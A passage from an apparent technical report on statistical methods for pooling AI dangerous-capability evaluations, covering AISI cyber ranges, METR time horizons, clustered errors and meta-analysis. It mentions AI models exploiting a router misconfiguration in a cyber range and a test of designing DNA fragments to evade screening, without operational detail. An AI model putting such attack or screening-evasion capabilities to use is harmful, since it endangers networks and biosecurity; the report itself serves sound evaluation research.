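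Counting completed steps gives more information about each run than recording only whether it reached the end. AISI reported that the early Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps over its ten attempts. Since three attempts reached the end, the other seven must have averaged about 18. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven AI models released up to February 2026, the best single run also completed 22 steps. The new model's average therefore matched the best earlier run, which is better evidence of progress than three completions in ten. However, the 32 steps are not separate tasks, because an AI model stuck at step 10 may never get to try step 11.

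AISI's chart of these results shades the area between the worst run and the best. Adding runs can widen this band but never narrow it. Readers may mistake it for a confidence interval, which gets narrower with more runs.

The results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, are far less ambiguous. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Long runs are more exposed to such faults, so leaving them out could overstate a slow AI model's success rate, but counting this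 one as a failure would still leave GPT-6 Astra at 92%.

Variation between runs can't explain the gap between Sol and the Astra models, and this conclusion hardly depends on how many attempts Sol made. If Sol failed three times, comparing those failures with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.002. If Sol failed 12 times, the p-value would be below 0.000001.

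The runs still varied a good deal in time and cost. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's medians were 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra had the same perfect success rate, but its medians were higher, at 42.6 hours and $429.

All of these runs were on one network. If success on different networks varied as much as success on the tasks in source Y, with a between-task variance of 0.16, the standard error for networks in general would be at least 40 points, however many runs AISI made. A single task also makes progress look more abrupt, because the success rate on it can go from 0% to 100% in one AI model release, while the average over many tasks of mixed difficulty changes much more slowly.

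Repeating a test can't correct a flaw in the cyber range it runs on. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's technical report on a router misconfiguration that let an AI model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. It still had no login credentials, but AISI describes the starting point as "a position of assumed compromise". Twelve successes in a row are therefore strong evidence about attacks that begin with some internal access, but weaker evidence about breaking in from outside.

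If Sol had the same head start, the comparison between the AI models is better supported than the claim about hardened networks. Thesis9 also reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Sol's failures are evidence about what it can do under those limits, and more runs under the same limits would not show what it could do without them. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately.

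## Tasks that resemble one another or appear in several sources

Repeated runs of one task tend to give similar results because the task is the same, and separate tasks can do so because they resemble one another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, describes a group of similar tasks, or task family, in which each task is to make a small crossword, one on a 3 by 3 grid and another on a 5 by 5 grid. An AI model that can make one can probably make the other.

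### The design effect

Let m be the number of tasks in each family and ρ the correlation between results on two tasks from the same family. If a single result has variance v, the total for a family has variance mv from the tasks themselves, plus m(m − 1)ρv from the pairs. Dividing by mv, the variance for unrelated tasks, gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Similar tasks need the same correction as repeated runs, where it made ten runs of one task equivalent to about 1.4 independent results. If source Y's 40 tasks come in 8 families of 5, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a family, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 40 tasks then carry as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the standard error of AI model C's score grows by a factor of √3, from 7.7 to 13.4 percentage points.

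Writing more tasks for the same families barely helps. With ten tasks in each family, source Y would have 80 tasks, equivalent to 14.5 independent ones, and no number of extra tasks in these families could raise that equivalent above 16. Adding eight new families of five tasks each would raise it to 27.

The correlation varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu found 0.74 among maths problems made from one template, but only 0.037 among coding tasks from one software repository. A small correlation still matters if the family is large. With a correlation of 0.037, 40 tasks from a single repository give about as much information as 16 independent ones.

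Correlation within groups of tasks needs correcting only if the groups would change when the tester wrote a new task set. Other groups are not families in this sense, even if their tasks are correlated. Qiu sorted 500 maths problems by subject and difficulty and found a correlation of 0.40 within the groups. Ordinary intervals still contained the true score 99% of the time when every draw kept the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

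### Clustered standard errors

The design effect requires a value for ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought into AI testing a method from the social sciences that works directly from the results. For each family, the analyst adds up the differences between the task results and the overall average, then squares that total. The clustered standard error is:

√(sum of the squared family totals) / n

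If the tasks in a family are unrelated, their differences mostly cancel before the squaring. If they rise and fall together, the differences accumulate.

This table splits source Y's results by family.

| Family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 22 |

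C averages two successes per family, so its family totals differ from the average by 3, 3, 0, 0, −1, −1, −2 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 28, and √28 divided by 40 is 0.132, or 13.2 percentage points.

Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one. That is a design effect of about 9, so the questions gave roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each maths question in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage.

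### When there are only a few families

Those benchmarks have hundreds of families, but most dangerous capability sets have far fewer. The clustered formula estimates the variation between families from the families in the set, and source Y has only eight, however many tasks they contain. The formula also compares each family with an average calculated from the same families, which makes the differences slightly too small. A standard estimate of ρ from the table is 0.24 for B, 0.52 for C and 0.49 for D, so it is hard to conclude much about the correlation from any one of them.

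Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. In *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, Hemming and Taljaard (2023) distinguish the well-known design effect from a second penalty that researchers often overlook. An interval based on few clusters needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. Hemming and Taljaard advise a correction when there are fewer than about 40 clusters.

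They describe a simple analysis that still works with few clusters: average each cluster and treat the averages as the data. C's success rates in the eight families are 100%, 100%, 40%, 40%, 20%, 20%, 0% and 0%. Their standard deviation is 40 points, so the standard error is 40/√8, or 14.1 points. With eight families, the t-distribution has seven degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.36, so C's interval runs from 7% to 73%. Treating the 40 tasks as independent would give an interval of 25% to 55%.

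*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) compares several other corrections developed by economists, including one that is equivalent to leaving out each cluster in turn and measuring how much the estimate moves. For a plain average over families of equal size, they all give the same 14.1 points. When sizes are unequal, the corrections differ, and the leave-one-out version usually gives the most reliable statistical tests.

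MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly flips the signs of all the deviations in randomly chosen clusters to show how large an effect chance alone could produce. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), the bootstrap raised a p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018 in an analysis with 22 clusters of tasks. With eight families, only 256 sign patterns are possible, so the resulting p-value is coarse.

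Ordinary resampling of whole families also gives intervals that are too narrow. In a simulation for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on analytical work, this method reached 91% coverage with 12 clusters, while a t-based interval reached 93% to 95% with 12 to 15. Qiu tested the exact structure of source Y, drawing five coding tasks from each of eight repositories, and resampling repositories again gave 91% coverage. With the same 40 tasks spread over fewer repositories, coverage fell to 82% with four, 53% with two, and zero with one, because every resample of a single repository is identical.

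Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other AI models' earlier results on the benchmark and widening the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 94% or 95% on the coding tasks, even with a single repository, and results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. The method seems the best option for a small task set with published results by task. But coverage fell as low as 76% for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. An analyst should therefore be careful about applying the method to source Z, which counts any success in five runs.

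A Bayesian alternative uses the beta-binomial distribution, with families in place of tasks and tasks in place of runs. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, this was the only method with correct coverage at every sample size, and Miller's clustered intervals were too narrow in small sets. However, the simulations favoured the Bayesian method because their data followed the same statistical model that it assumes.

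### METR's bootstrap and its weights

METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, which contain between 1 and 20 tasks each. To get a confidence interval for an AI model's time horizon, METR resamples the results at three levels:

1. Draw 80 or so families at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
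3. Within each task drawn, draw runs with replacement.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve that relates success to task length, and read off the time horizon.
5. Repeat the whole procedure thousands of times (10,000 in the original paper) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing families assumes that METR's families are independent of one another and are a random sample of those it might have written. Drawing tasks assumes the same about the tasks within a family, and drawing runs assumes that attempts at a task differ only by chance.

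Leaving a level out of the resampling treats that part of the test as fixed. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computer applications, measured the effect in a simulation. Resampling only the runs gave intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Also resampling the environment settings raised this to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%. Results on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page suggest why resampling only the runs is inadequate. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

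Resampling tasks within families counts some variation twice, as resampling runs within tasks does. For C in source Y, resampling families alone gives a standard error of 13.2 points, and also resampling tasks within them raises it to 14.1. Here the double counting happens to cancel the bias from having few families, but the interval is still too narrow because it lacks the larger t multiplier. Another way to handle these levels is to fit a single statistical model to all the results, an approach Nguyen and Fithian compared with the bootstrap in 2026.

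METR also weights each task by 1/√m, where m is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks has four times the influence of a family with one task. It would have 16 times the influence if all tasks had equal weight, and the same influence if all families did. Kwa and colleagues used this weighting to keep large families from dominating the results. In their original suite, 66 of the 170 tasks were very short and came from five families.

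The choice of weights implies an assumption about ρ, the correlation between tasks in the same family. If all families have the same expected success rate, the most precise average gives each task in a family of m a weight of 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). That equals 1/√m when ρ is 1/(1 + √m), or 0.33 for a family of four and 0.20 for a family of 16. Weighting all tasks equally is most precise when ρ is zero, and weighting all families equally is most precise when ρ is one. If families differ in difficulty, the weights also change what the average describes, because they determine how much each kind of task counts. The choice made little difference for METR, which found that dropping the weights changed time horizons by less than 10%.

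### Errors that several AI models share

AI models that attempt the same tasks share part of their chance error, so comparing them task by task narrows the uncertainty interval for the difference between their scores. Across the 13 AI models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the average correlation between two models' success rates by task was 0.73, and it was still 0.40 after adjusting for task length. They concluded that the trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's time horizon.

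The reason is the covariance, which measures how far two errors move together:

variance of the gap = variance of B + variance of D − 2 × covariance

In source Y, B's score has a variance of 96 squared percentage points and D's has a variance of 196, after correcting for having eight families. Multiplying their deviations family by family, adding the products and scaling the total in the same way gives a covariance of 96. The variance of the gap between the two scores is 96 + 196 − 2 × 96 = 100, so the gap has a standard error of 10 points. Miller's paired version of the clustered formula, with the same correction, gives the same standard error when applied to the gains in each family, which are 1, 3, 2, 4, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

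| Standard error in source Y | If the errors were independent | With shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of B, C and D | 7.4 points | 11.9 points |
| Gap from B to D | 17.1 points | 10.0 points |
| Gain per AI model, from B to D | 8.6 points | 5.0 points |

Sharing tasks therefore makes the overall level less certain but the slope more certain. After the correction for related tasks, the 30-point gap between B and D has an interval of 6 to 54 points, so D is still clearly better. An analyst who corrected for families but ignored the covariance would get an interval of −10 to 70 points and miss the improvement.

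METR's figures show the same contrast on a larger scale. The original paper estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249 days, or about 19% either way. But the error bars on a single time horizon have usually been about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026). Some of the difference comes from the length of the series, which spans six years and time horizons from seconds to about an hour. Errors in comparisons between individual AI models are only "a bit smaller" than errors in each model's time horizon, and METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

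Shared error cancels between AI models only if the tasks are unusually hard, or unusually easy, for all of them. When METR removed the public tasks from its suite, most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than about 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR noted that Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this type of optimisation problem. Including or excluding five such tasks can therefore change the apparent step from one AI model to the next.

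METR runs its bootstrap separately for each AI model, so the resulting error bars do not include the covariance between models. To get an interval for a gap or a slope, an analyst has to draw one set of tasks, apply it to all the models, calculate the gap or slope, and repeat. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that tune machine-learning systems, does this with 20,000 draws.

### The same tasks in two sources

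Two sources that test an AI model on the same public tasks also share errors, but here the shared errors make a pooled estimate look too precise. Suppose another organisation, source W, tests C on source Y's 40 tasks with one run each. As in the earlier example of repeated runs, let the variance be 0.16 between tasks and 0.08 between runs, and ignore the families for now. Each source's score has a variance of 0.24/40, or 0.006. Both scores depend on the same choice of tasks, so their covariance is 0.16/40, or 0.004.

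An analyst who treats the sources as independent halves the variance and reports a standard error of 5.5 points for the average. The correct variance is (0.006 + 0.006 + 2 × 0.004)/4 = 0.005, which gives a standard error of 7.1 points, compared with 7.7 for Source Y alone. Source W has in effect added only a second run at each task. Once the families are included, the correct standard error is 13.0 points, while assuming the sources are independent gives 9.5.

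If only some of the tasks overlap, the covariance is:

number of shared tasks × between-task variance / (tasks in the first set × tasks in the second)

If six of source X's 12 tasks were also among source Y's 40, the covariance would be 0.002 and the correlation between the two sources' errors would be about 0.18. This is a modest problem, and ignoring it would do much less harm than ignoring a complete overlap.

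Overlap can also matter less for steps than for scores. If C's improvement over B varies little from task to task, with the variance of 0.02 used earlier, and each task is run once, most of the error in each source's step is run noise. The sources do not share that noise, so the correlation between their estimated steps is 0.11. With ten runs per task, it rises to 0.56. Checking for shared tasks is therefore most important when the sources run each task many times.

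An analyst can look for overlap by comparing task lists, or the competitions, repositories and papers the tasks came from. Different tasks from one competition may still belong to the same family. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, so pooling METR's results with a developer's own RE-Bench scores would count those five twice. Overlap also affects comparisons between versions of one suite. METR's two suites share 155 tasks, but METR (2026) points out that its intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. A new estimate that falls inside the old interval is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

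When results are available by task, the remedy is to give each distinct task one identifier across all sources. The bootstrap then draws identifiers and includes all of that task's results, from every source and AI model, each time it draws one. Another option is two-way clustering, which MacKinnon and colleagues explain. The analyst adds the variance with results grouped by task to the variance with results grouped by source, then subtracts the variance with results grouped by each combination of task and source, which would otherwise be counted twice. This method needs a reasonable number of both tasks and sources, and three sources are too few.

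If the sources publish only totals but the task lists are known, the analyst can keep one source's score for a duplicated set or use the covariance formula above. If the lists are secret, the analyst can calculate the pooled error twice, assuming no overlap and then complete overlap. For sources Y and W, with no task families, the results are 5.5 and 7.1 points.

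## Results that are reported in different ways

Correcting for repeated runs and related tasks requires knowing how many tasks the source used, how many times it ran each one, and what it counted as a success. Sources report these facts in different forms and sometimes leave them out.

### What sources publish with a score

Three cyber tests from 2026 show how much such tests vary. Anthropic used ExploitBench, a set of 41 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. AISI used The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) compares six AI agents on attacks against websites and internal networks.

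| Test | Runs per task | Effort limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (Anthropic) | 5 in each of two set-ups | 300 turns | Full exploits, out of 410 runs |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | 5 to 15, depending on AI model and budget | 10 or 100 million tokens | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
| *AgentCyberRange* | At least 3 | 150 or 500 steps, and two hours | "Pass@3 (Avg.)" |

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, ten on each of 41 bugs. The total combines two set-ups. In half the runs the model made one uninterrupted attempt, and in the other half software prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The total also doesn't show how many of the bugs the model can exploit, because the 222 successes could come from as few as 23 bugs or from all 41. The standard error of the 54% success rate is 2.5 points if all runs are independent,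 and 7.8 points if runs on the same bug always have the same result.

For three older AI models in its chart, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. The band from the worst run to the best may therefore get narrower beyond 10 million tokens, even though there is less evidence there.

"Pass@3" usually means that at least one of three runs succeeded, but "Avg." could refer to an average over tasks or over the three runs. An AI model with a 30% chance of success in each run on every task would score 66% if the average is over tasks and 30% if it is over runs.

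Developers also report biology test results in different ways. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks for help with faulty laboratory protocols. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its result, but unlike the other two, it gave no human scores for comparison.

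The answer format also differed. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked both models to pick every correct answer. On that harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. In log-odds, o3's gain over o1 is zero in the first format and 0.38 in the second.

A software update to a test can change how AI models rank. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT in 2026, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and publishes 95% bootstrap intervals with the new scores. But an analyst who compared Claude Mythos 5.1's 58% on the new version with Opus 5's old score would see a one-point loss instead of a three-point gain.

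### Missing and unlabelled error bars

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, writing as statsforevals) examines the error bars that developers and benchmark organisations publish. Most extended one standard error either side of the score, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time, and many had no clear label. Scale AI's leaderboard calls its bars a "range", and Epoch AI labels its bars in only two views of its data. METR's time horizon page was the only example Arawjo found with labelled 95% intervals. He also cites a count in which 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test.

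Studies of related fields found similar gaps. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) examined 46 studies and found that 39% gave no measure of variability and 22% gave a "±" value without explaining it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed hiring tests and found that 21 of 28 sets of results gave only point estimates.

An analyst who mistakes an error bar of one standard error for a 95% interval will divide it by 1.96 when no division is needed. The resulting standard error is too small, so the analyst pools the test as though it had 3.8 times as many tasks.

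*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. To meet it, developers must report the number of test items, the scoring method, the most relevant summary statistics (usually the mean and the maximum) and an uncertainty measure, with the confidence level if this is a confidence interval. Full credit also requires the number of runs and the limits on time or tokens. Developers should say whether they tried other test conditions and publish those results.

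These details would settle most of the ambiguities above, but the standard has gaps for anyone building a series. None of its 28 criteria requires results for each task. One of its example answers also shows how easily set-ups get mixed. In a sample table, an imaginary AI model's score rises from 47.3% to 63.7%, but the higher score comes from better tools, a larger budget and taking the best of five runs instead of their mean. Another row shows that the tools alone add 5.3 points, but the table doesn't separate the effect of the budget from that of the scoring rule.

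When Reed and colleagues checked the three 2025 documents against the standard, at least one developer partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, but none fully described how it had tried to get the best performance from its AI model. They chose developers with unusually detailed documents, so typical practice was probably worse. Their impression is that reporting has improved. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on 52 papers to propose a broader framework that covers every kind of AI test.

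### Recovering counts and standard errors

If a source gives a percentage and the number of tasks, the analyst can usually recover the number of successes by multiplying and rounding to the nearest whole number. A score of 42% on 12 tasks must mean 5 successes, because 4 would give 33% and 6 would give 50%. The usual formulas for intervals and log-odds then apply.

On a test with n tasks, possible scores are 100/n percentage points apart. With fewer than 100 tasks, a percentage rounded to a whole number matches at most one count of successes. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, so eight or nine counts round to each percentage from 1% to 99%. This rounding hardly matters near 50%, where the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, but it matters near 0% and 100%. A score reported as 100% could include up to four failures, and the log-odds are 5.4 for 865 successes and 4 failures but infinite for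 a perfect score.

Some reported percentages match no whole number of successes, which helps show how they were calculated. For example, no whole number of successes in 12 gives 35%, so a source reporting that figure for 12 tasks must have averaged several runs, left out tasks or given partial credit. In the task-by-task Cybench data of Zhang and colleagues, the highest average is 25.7%, which would mean 10.28 problems out of 40. This figure is the average credit for completed subtasks, not the share of problems solved.

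If a source leaves out the number of tasks, the percentage gives only an upper limit on the standard error. AI model C's 58% in source X could be 7 of 12, 11 of 19 or 29 of 50, with standard errors of 14, 11 and 7 points. No set of fewer than 12 tasks can produce a score that rounds to 58%, so the standard error is at most 14 points if the tasks are independent. A score of 50% gives almost no limit, since one success in two tasks would produce it.

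Scores on a subset of a benchmark's problems add further uncertainty, because the results on the omitted problems are unknown. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reproduces a chart of Cybench scores rising from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Some of those scores are developers' results on subsets of the problems. If the 82% were 28 of 34 problems, the score on all 40 could be anything from 70% to 85%, depending on how many of the other six the model would solve.

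An analyst can also use the standard error formula to identify an unlabelled error bar. For C's 40% on the 40 tasks of source Y, a bar of ±7.7 points matches one standard error and ±15 points matches a 95% interval. A bar of ±2.8 points is too narrow for either, but it would match a 95% interval from ten runs per task that includes only the variation between runs. According to statsforevals, Anthropic has labelled some bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems". If that means resampling only the runs, those bars apply to benchmark accuracy and are too narrow for a forecast.

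### Why a best-of-several score cannot be converted

Suppose an AI model solves a given task with probability q in a single run. It fails K independent runs with probability (1 − q) to the power K, so a source that counts any success in K runs measures:

best-of-K score = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − q)^K

This average depends on how q varies between tasks as well as on its mean. With an average single-run success rate of 30%, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, if all tasks are equally hard. If the AI model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, the score stays at 30%. For the same average rate, the beta-binomial distribution from the earlier example, with a correlation of two thirds between runs, gives 45%.

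The same problem arises in reverse with Source Z, which counts a task as solved if any of five runs succeeds. It reported 5 of 8 tasks solved for C and 7 of 8 for D. The table shows the single-run success rates that would produce those scores, ignoring chance error.

| Assumption about the tasks in Z | C, single run | D, single run | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 18% | 34% | 0.87 |
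| Runs agree as in the earlier example | 45% | 76% | 1.33 |
| Each always solved or never solved | 63% | 88% | 1.44 |

C's single-run rate could therefore be from 18% to 63%, so Z's scores are useless for judging C's level. The step varies less, from 0.87 to 1.44, if the same assumption holds for both AI models. All three values exceed the steps in X and Y, but the step as reported has a standard error of 1.29 and an interval from −1.10 to 3.97.

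If Z published the number of successes at each task, the analyst could average them and get the single-run rate directly. With enough runs, the conversion also works in the other direction. If an AI model succeeded in c of N runs at a task, the chance that a random selection of K of those runs includes at least one success is:

1 − (ways to choose K of the N − c failures) / (ways to choose K of all N runs)

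For two successes in ten runs, with K = 5, this gives 1 − 56/252, or 78%. But X and Y made only one run per task, so their results can't be converted to Z's scale either.

### The effect of effort limits and test software

Every tester has to end an AI model's attempt at a task at some point, and that limit affects the score. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular each gave models far larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. A low limit therefore understates the ability of newer models more, which makes progress look slower. Raising the limit partway through a series makes progress look faster. AISI notes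 that some organisations now publish their limits, but that the practice is inconsistent. It also cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not extend to all software tasks.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured a larger effect in a study of 291 cyber tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, lists seven benchmarks that Lyptus used, including Cybench. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon was 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. At the growth rate Lyptus estimated for AI models since 2024, an increase of that size would otherwise take about ten months.

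Some of this gain may come from luck. Lyptus reran the tasks the AI model had failed, which gave it a second chance as well as more tokens. On a task the model solves half the time, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 75%, even without more tokens. If the model nearly always fails a task for lack of tokens, a second attempt with the same budget adds almost nothing, so the size of the bias depends on how consistent the model's runs are. Continuing the failed runs from where they stopped, or rerunning every task with the larger budget, would avoid the problem.

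Refusals can distort a score even more. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench challenges and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol only 9.4%. Sol refused 90.6% of the attempts and succeeded in all the others. Spending limits also affected scores in this study. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 76.1% under a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% under a cap of $2.10.

Changing the test software can also affect results. When METR moved from its own platform, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five AI models on the same tasks with both. The table gives their 50% time horizons.

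| AI model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

METR compared the success rates task by task and found significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3, both of which did better on Vivaria. It suspects that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon changed about as much as GPT-4o's, but that change could be due to chance. On METR's newer task suite, o3's time horizon was nearly the same on both platforms, at 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. The platform therefore seems to have had a small but real effect that differed between AI models. Correcting all five models by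 the average change of −6% would still leave GPT-4o's time horizon on Inspect 30% too low and Sonnet 4.5's 44% too high.

### Excluding, adjusting or bounding a result

The simplest way to handle a result like Z's is to exclude it. In the invented data this loses little information, because Z would get only 11% of the weight in a precision-weighted average. With source Y alone, the estimated step from C to D is 0.61, with an interval from −0.28 to 1.49. Exclusion is riskier when the excluded results differ systematically from the rest. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public records on 62 AI models. Estimates of training compute existed for all 35 models with downloadable weights but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. Dropping incomplete records would remove mostly closed models, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

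Adjusting a score requires an estimate of how much the set-up changed it, ideally from running the same AI models under both set-ups. The adjustment should also cover the whole series. In the Cybench chart that Irregular reproduces, the scores of some older AI models were lowered because the problems may have been in their training data. If newer AI models had the same advantage, lowering only the older scores would make progress look faster than it was.

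A third option is to give each source an unknown offset, a constant added to the log-odds of every AI model it tests. Only differences within each source then count, much as in the comparison of X and Y. Joint statistical models can estimate such offsets, but the method fails if the set-up helps some AI models more than others, as METR's platforms and the two VCT formats did. Costa tested whether the offset was constant for seven AI models that METR had measured with both its old and new task suites. If it were, the logarithms of the new and old time horizons would fall on a line with a slope of 1. The estimated slope was 1.21, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Seven AI models are few for such a test, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to reliably detect a 10% departure from a slope of 1.

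When nobody knows the size of the effect, the analyst can calculate the answer under the best and worst assumptions. Anthropic's perfect score on 35 of the 40 Cybench problems becomes a range of 87.5% to 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score becomes 9.4% to 100%, which correctly shows that the test provides almost no information about its ability. In the worst case for Z, each of C's tasks is either always or never solved and D's tasks are all equally hard, so the single-run rate falls from 63% to 34% and the step is −1.17. Reversing these assumptions gives a step of 3.47. Two successive AI models are unlikely to have such different patterns, but only task-by-task results could rule this out.

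An offset is the best default for measuring a rate when a source has kept its set-up fixed. If the source changed its scoring rule or budget from one AI model to the next, the offset does not usefully correct for the change, and the analyst should exclude the step between those two models unless some AI models were tested under both set-ups. Bounds are most useful for checking whether missing results could reverse the conclusion.

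### Tests that a source stops reporting

Sources tend to drop a test once AI models do well on it. The four cyber tests that Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos 5.1 no longer include Cybench, on which Claude Mythos Preview had a perfect score. A plain average of the remaining scores then understates progress, as it did for AI model D when source X dropped out.

Comparing AI models within each test avoids that error but leaves a smaller one in the opposite direction. Suppose a source retires a 12-task set as soon as an AI model solves at least 11. An AI model with a true success rate of 80% has a 27% chance of doing so by luck. In those cases its score averages 94%, or 14 percentage points too high, and no later result on the set corrects it. The last measured increase before a set is retired therefore tends to be too large. With 40 tasks and a threshold of 37, the same AI model would have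 only a 3% chance of reaching it.

A source could remove most of this bias by testing one more AI model before dropping the set, or by rerunning the AI model that triggered the decision and publishing only the new runs. An analyst who knows the retirement rule can treat the missing scores as probably high instead of ignoring them, but this depends on why the set was retired. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which AI models design DNA fragments to evade screening, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of the ten pathogens in that test, so a missing score for its successor would not suggest near-perfect performance.

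## Combining summary results with the methods of meta-analysis

An outside analyst often has only totals, such as 5 of 12 tasks solved in one source and 10 of 40 in another. Medical researchers face the same problem with clinical trials that are too small to settle a question alone, and they call their methods for combining published results meta-analysis. In an AI series, tasks correspond to patients, and the older and newer AI models to the two treatments. A step is the same calculation as what medical statisticians call a log odds ratio.

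### Weighting results by their precision

Suppose two sources estimate the same step with independent errors of variance v₁ and v₂. An average that gives them weights of a and 1 − a has variance a²v₁ + (1 − a)²v₂. This is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1 divided by that source's variance, hence the name inverse-variance weighting. For any number of sources:

pooled step = sum of (step / variance) / sum of (1 / variance)

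standard error = 1 / √(sum of (1 / variance))

In the invented data, sources X and Y both tested AI models B and C.

| Source | Step from B to C | Standard error | 1 / variance | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.46 | 26% |
| Y | 0.69 | 0.49 | 4.21 | 74% |
| Pooled | 0.69 | 0.42 | 5.67 | 100% |

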